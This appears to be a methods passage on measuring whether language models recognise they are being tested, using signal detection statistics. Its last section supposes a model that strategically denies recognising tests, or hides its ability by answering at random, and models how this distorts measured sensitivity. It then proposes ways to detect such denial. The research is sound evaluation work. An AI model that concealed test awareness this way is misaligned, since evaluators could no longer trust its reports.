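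Wording matters far more to models than to most people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites studies in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a study uses several wordings and pools the answers before calculating d', differences in threshold between the wordings will look like poor sensitivity. Here is a made-up model with a d' of 2 under both of two wordings:

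| Answers | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Second wording | 97.7% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Pooled | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 |

The pooled row describes neither wording. Researchers should calculate d' and c for each wording first, then report the average and the spread. They should do the same for different system prompts, temperatures or models.

With a hosted model, researchers may not know which observer they tested. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' systems. They asked for a temperature of 0.5, but some of the models accept only their own default, and the service doesn't report which temperature it applied. It may also send requests for the same model name to different versions over time. Companies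 also update models without notice. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. It helps to record the exact version, date and settings, and to run a small fixed set of transcripts at the start and end of data collection to check whether the observer has changed.

### Where the noise comes from

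In a hearing experiment, the same faint tone can sound different from one trial to the next because the listener's nervous system is noisy. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the highest-scoring word, so it may give the same answer to a transcript every time, though hosted models sometimes vary a little even then. When the answers don't vary, the spread in evidence used to calculate d' comes entirely from differences between transcripts.

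A hit rate means something different for a model at temperature zero than for a human listener. If a listener detects 69% of identical tones, each tone has a 69% chance of a "yes". If the model has a hit rate of 69%, it labels the same 69% of tests as tests on every run and misses the same 31%, so asking again won't catch them. But researchers can collect the missed tests and look for what they have in common, which they can't do with identical tones.

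A temperature above zero adds noise from sampling, which lowers d', as the earlier example of yes-or-no answers showed. The size of this noise follows from the probability of "yes", σ(m/T). Choosing "yes" with that probability is equivalent to adding a random number to the margin m and answering "yes" if the total is positive. The random number has a standard deviation of about 1.8 × T. If the average margins for tests and deployment cases are D apart, and the margins within each class have a spread of s, the two sources of variance add up:

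d' ≈ D/√(s² + 3.3T²)

The formula is approximate because the added noise isn't exactly normally distributed. Suppose D is 3, s is 2, and the midpoint between the two classes is at a margin of −1.

| Temperature | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

Researchers should therefore not compare d' values from studies that used different temperatures.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources of noise prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently, and data noise comes from which questions the researchers happened to choose. Wang points out that experimenters usually can't measure prediction noise in people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. It is easier to measure in models because experimenters can ask the same question again in a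 new conversation.

Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. For one-word answers, a majority vote over enough samples gives the same result as temperature zero, because "yes" is the more likely answer exactly when the margin is positive. If the model reasons before it answers, the margin can differ between samples, so the majority answer may not match the answer at temperature zero.

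Which d' to report depends on the purpose. To predict how often a deployed model will report tests, researchers should use its deployed temperature and one answer per transcript. To measure how well the model can rank transcripts, they should use margins or averages over many answers, so that sampling noise doesn't hide the ranking.

### Repeated answers are not new trials

Suppose a study has 50 tests and 50 real sessions and asks the model about each one 20 times. That gives 1,000 answers for each class, but answers about the same transcript resemble each other. If their correlation is r, then n transcripts sampled k times carry as much information about the hit rate as this many independent answers:

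effective sample = n × k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| Samples per transcript | Answers per class | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 62 |
| No limit | No limit | 62.5 |

At temperature zero, the correlation between repeated answers to the same transcript is 1, so the effective sample size stays at 50 however many times the researchers repeat the question. Fifteen more transcripts would add more information than any number of repeats.

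Treating answers as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in d'. For a model with d' = 1 and c = 0, doing so with the 1,000 answers per class gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1. The correct interval is about 0.5 to 1.5, about four times as wide. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and cites an estimate that uncorrected standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

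A simple remedy is to resample whole transcripts. Researchers draw transcripts at random from each class, with replacement, and keep all the answers about a transcript together. They then recalculate d', repeat both steps several thousand times, and report the range of the middle 95% of the values. If the transcripts come in groups, such as twenty from one benchmark, researchers should draw whole groups, because transcripts from the same benchmark also resemble each other.

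Repeated runs of one model can't substitute for a sample of different observers. Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per model. Each was a separate series of requests, with a seed that determined the stimuli and their order. A significant result across the 30 shows that the pattern would probably recur in the same model with other stimuli from the same pool. It isn't evidence about other models in the way that a result from 30 people would be evidence about other people. Lin recommends treating a comparison of fewer than five independent models as a description of those models only.

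Repeated answers are more useful when researchers compare two models or two conditions on the same transcripts. A transcript that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in such paired comparisons.

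An experiment that shows the same transcripts under several stated base rates is a comparison of this kind. Twenty answers per transcript would add little precision to the estimate of the model's d' on tests in general, but they could add much more to the estimate of how far the base rate moved its threshold.

### Stimuli that the observer wrote

In a hearing experiment, the psychologist makes the tones that the listener judges, but a language model often judges text that it wrote itself. This can change d' greatly, as Cacioli found when he measured the probabilities that his three models assigned to answers they had not chosen.

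He first compared each model's correct answers with its own wrong answers. In most conditions the log-probabilities hardly distinguished them, with a d_a of about zero. When he replaced the model's own mistakes with wrong answers drawn at random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. In a separate four-option test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, equivalent to a d' of 3.3, whereas the log-probabilities of its own answers had given only 1.39.

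This happens because a model writes text to which it assigns high probability, so its own mistakes are about the hardest wrong answers for it to tell from right ones. Each of these values depends on where the wrong answers came from, so none of them is the model's true sensitivity to right and wrong answers.

Reports of being tested have the same problem when each judge reads its own transcripts, as in parts of EvalDetectBench and in the UK institute's study. Having every judge also read a common set of transcripts would help show whether a higher score comes from a better judge or from more obvious tests.

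### One long conversation or many short ones

People remember earlier trials, so psychologists have to randomise the order and accept some carry-over. With a model, researchers can start a new conversation for every trial. If they don't, the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later trials.

Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, tried both methods in an experiment on invented names. English speakers tend to take a name that ends in a vowel, such as Corla, as a woman's and one like Corlak as a man's. Three models completed sentences about such names, and the researchers counted feminine pronouns. For GPT-3.5, the shares for the two kinds of name were 64% and 34% in one long conversation but 68% and 8% in separate ones. Treating the vowel endings as the signal gives these values of d':

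| Model | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Carry-over is a likely reason for the lower values, since a model that has just written several sentences about women may continue in the same way. But the two versions also placed the instructions differently, and all three models are now old.

The order of items can make a model's earlier answers seem to bias its later ones even when they don't. In an experiment in *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged a series of items in one conversation. With clearly positive items first and clearly negative ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the third position to 100% by the fourteenth. "No" was the right answer for the items from that position on, so the rise need not reflect a self-reinforcing habit. When positive and negative items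 alternated, the answers didn't drift significantly, but each could still have depended on the one before without producing an overall trend. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the previous answer helps to predict the next one.

Psychologists often control for order effects by giving half of the participants one order and half the other, which works well if order affects every item equally. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models with people on judgements about a man and a woman in various professions. Whether the man or the woman came first had no significant effect on people, but it had a large effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the size of that effect varied greatly between professions. Running every item in both orders is therefore a safer design for models.

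Earlier answers can also change how a model uses a rating scale. Marks and Vollberg asked two models how intensely they would feel about winning or losing various sums. When each sum was in a separate conversation, the models rated £10 only about 1.5 times as intensely as £1. When the models could see their earlier ratings, the ratio was between two and four. When all the sums appeared in one prompt, it was between seven and ten.

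If ratings of how test-like a transcript seems behave in the same way, a rating of 70 out of 100 would represent different amounts of evidence in the three set-ups, and the values of c would not be comparable. AUROC would not change if every rating were stretched by the same rule. But in the conversations where earlier ratings were visible, some runs of a model used the scale evenly and others went almost straight to the extremes. Pooling ratings from several such runs would distort the ranking that AUROC depends on.

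Feedback adds another kind of carry-over. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell their own words from a user's. In half of the word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the model made up the second word. Later in the same conversation, the researchers asked the model whether each second word had come from the user or from itself. In some conversations, they told the model after each answer whether it was right.

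Averaged over six models, the results were as follows, with the model's own words as the signal:

| Condition | Own words called own | User's words called own | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 24% | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Feedback | 57% | 44% | 0.3 | 0 |

By this calculation, feedback removed the models' average reluctance to claim a word as their own but did not improve their sensitivity. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the improvement on the models' own words as more than a shift in criterion. We can't tell from the averages whether they are right, because the averages combine models that changed in opposite ways. In the shorter conversations, feedback raised the d' of Llama 3.3 70B from 2.0 to 2.3, but Gemma 3 12B's d' became negative (−0.95). The researchers conclude that Gemma had begun to swap its two answers.

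Researchers should by default measure reports of being tested in separate conversations. People adjust their criterion over a session as they find out how common the signal is, but a model that starts afresh each time can't, so its criterion, c, reflects only its training and the prompt. To study how a model would behave after a long run of tests, researchers should keep earlier trials in the conversation, and they then have to treat each conversation, not each answer, as the independent unit.

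### Perfect scores

When a hit rate is 100% or a false-alarm rate is 0%, its z is infinite and so is d'. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, describe the usual repairs as arbitrary. One of the most common is the log-linear correction, which Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared with an alternative in simulations. It adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), so the corrected hit rate is

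(hits + 0.5)/(tests + 1)

A perfect record then has a finite z, but its size depends on the number of trials:

| Trials in each class | z of a perfect hit rate | d' if there are also no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.69 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 6.6 |

Two models that never make a mistake can differ by more than 3 in d' because one was tested in a larger study. Models often perform perfectly, since the relevant information may be plainly visible in the prompt, whereas people rarely do in a well-designed perceptual task. In Devbunova's study of format, the probe with a d' of about 5.5 had a false-alarm rate of zero. Counting that rate as 0.5% instead of 0.05% would lower the d' to 4.8.

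Ranjan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their first experiment, where the question about each word followed immediately. All six models identified every one of their own words, which were still in front of them. With the correction, the hit rate was about 0.997 and its z about 2.75 for every model. Both measures then depend on the false-alarm rate alone:

d' = 2.75 − z(FA)

c = −(2.75 + z(FA))/2

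When Ranjan and colleagues split the task over several turns, Gemma 3 12B claimed all of its own words, but also 52% of the user's. Its d' still comes to about 2.7, which would normally indicate an excellent observer. A perfect record on about 144 words is also compatible with a true hit rate of 98%, which would give a d' of 2.0. The researchers warn that d' and c can't separate sensitivity from bias here. The number of trials is also uncertain, because the methods section gives 72 words of each kind while the totals imply 144. With 72, a perfect record would have a z of about 2.5.

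Small samples cause a subtler problem in their second experiment, where they calculated d' separately for each conversation and averaged the results. The shorter conversations tested only five words of each kind. If the researchers used the same correction there, d' could not exceed about 2.8. An unbiased observer with a true d' of 3 would average about 2.3, almost exactly the value for Llama 3.3 with feedback. With ten words of each kind, the same observer would average about 2.7. Longer conversations would therefore raise the measured d' even if the true d' stayed the same. Without feedback, Llama's measured d' fell from 2.0 in the shorter conversations to 1.6 in the longer ones, so the real decline was probably larger.

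The best remedy is harder material that leaves room for errors in both classes. Where that isn't possible, researchers should report the raw counts and use the same number of trials for every model. Margins or other graded scores can also help, because they can be summarized with an AUROC, which needs no correction. AUROC still has a ceiling, but it is 1 whatever the size of the study. When there are many short conversations, a statistical model can estimate d' from all of them together, which avoids correcting each one separately.

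### An observer that may not answer honestly

An experimenter can usually assume that a volunteer has no settled policy about admitting to hearing tones, although a patient may pretend not to hear and a volunteer may say what the experimenter seems to want. A language model may have such a policy about tests, because its training may have taught it to deny knowing that it is being tested, or to remark on tests readily. It might also adapt its answer to the consequences it expects.

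Some response policies involve no deception. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 understood that a speaker had made an embarrassing remark without knowing the facts. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew, but succeeded when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. It had apparently worked out the answer but didn't state it without near certainty. Asking which answer is more likely can get around this problem.

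If a model always says "real use", its answers carry no information about whether it can tell tests from real use. The hit and false-alarm rates are both zero and d' can't be calculated, though the margins may still rank the transcripts. A policy of denial that depends on the evidence is harder to recognise, because it produces ordinary-looking values of d' and c. Suppose an observer has a d' of 2 and would put its threshold at the midpoint if it were honest. The table shows what happens if it denies being tested when the evidence is strong.

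| Policy | H | FA | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Denies when evidence is over 1 unit above the midpoint | 34% | 14% | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Denies when evidence is over half a unit above the midpoint | 15% | 9% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Always gives the opposite answer | 16% | 84% | −2.0 | 0 |

The model in the third row tells the two classes apart as well as the honest one does, but its answers make it look like a poor and rather cautious observer. The strategy has lowered d' as well as raising c, so calculating the two quantities no longer separates ability from willingness to report. A high d' in the answers still proves that the model can discriminate between these transcripts, but a low d' may be a result of the strategy rather than an inability to discriminate.

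Researchers can make such a strategy harder to sustain in several ways, such as making the tests more obvious. If they add flaws that raise the evidence in every test by one unit, the honest observer's hit rate rises from 84% to 98%. The hit rate of the model in the second row falls from 34% to 14%, because more tests now exceed the point at which it starts to deny being tested. A model that couldn't recognise tests would not get worse as the signs became clearer.

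Psychologists use forced choice to catch people who fake memory loss, because someone who avoids the right answers scores below chance. A model that guessed would get 40 or fewer of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time. A score that low would not prove that the model was lying, because features that point to the wrong answer can also push scores below chance, as Laubrock found with texts by people and AI. A model could also hide its ability from this test by choosing at random.

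Another option is to vary the apparent consequences of the answer. An honest observer should stay on one ROC curve when these change. If a model's points fall on a lower curve only when recognising a test would seem to count against it, strategic answering becomes a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's comparison of two versions of a disclosed test, described earlier, applied the same logic to remarks in a model's reasoning. Researchers with access to earlier versions of a model can also measure it before and after the training that might have taught it to deny recognising tests.

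With open models, internal measurements add evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A probe with a much higher d' than the answers can't by itself distinguish a strategy from a weak readout, but how the answers vary with the probe's score would be more informative. If the model applies an honest threshold, the share of "test" answers should keep rising with the score. Under the strategies in the second and third rows, it should rise and then fall, because the tests the model denies would include the most obvious ones.

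That check depends on the probe, which may be detecting the format or source of the text instead. An intervention could give stronger evidence. Removing the direction behind refusals, as Macar and colleagues did in their study of injected concepts, might also reveal that a model recognizes tests but has been trained not to report it. The experiment would need real sessions as well as tests, because removing the direction might make the model claim to be tested when it isn't.

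### What a study should report

A reader can't judge a claim about sensitivity or criterion without at least the following:

- The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with the raw counts behind them and any correction for rates of 0% or 100%.
- The full ROC curve, from graded scores or several thresholds, so that readers can check whether the two classes have equal spread.
- Intervals that come from resampling transcripts, along with the number of transcripts, the number of answers about each and how strongly those answers agree.
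- Results for each of several wordings, including one that reverses the meaning of "yes".
- The noise class, meaning which deployment transcripts the study used, where they came from, which models wrote them and how they differ from the tests.
- The observer, meaning the exact model version, date, system prompt and temperature, and whether each trial had its own conversation.
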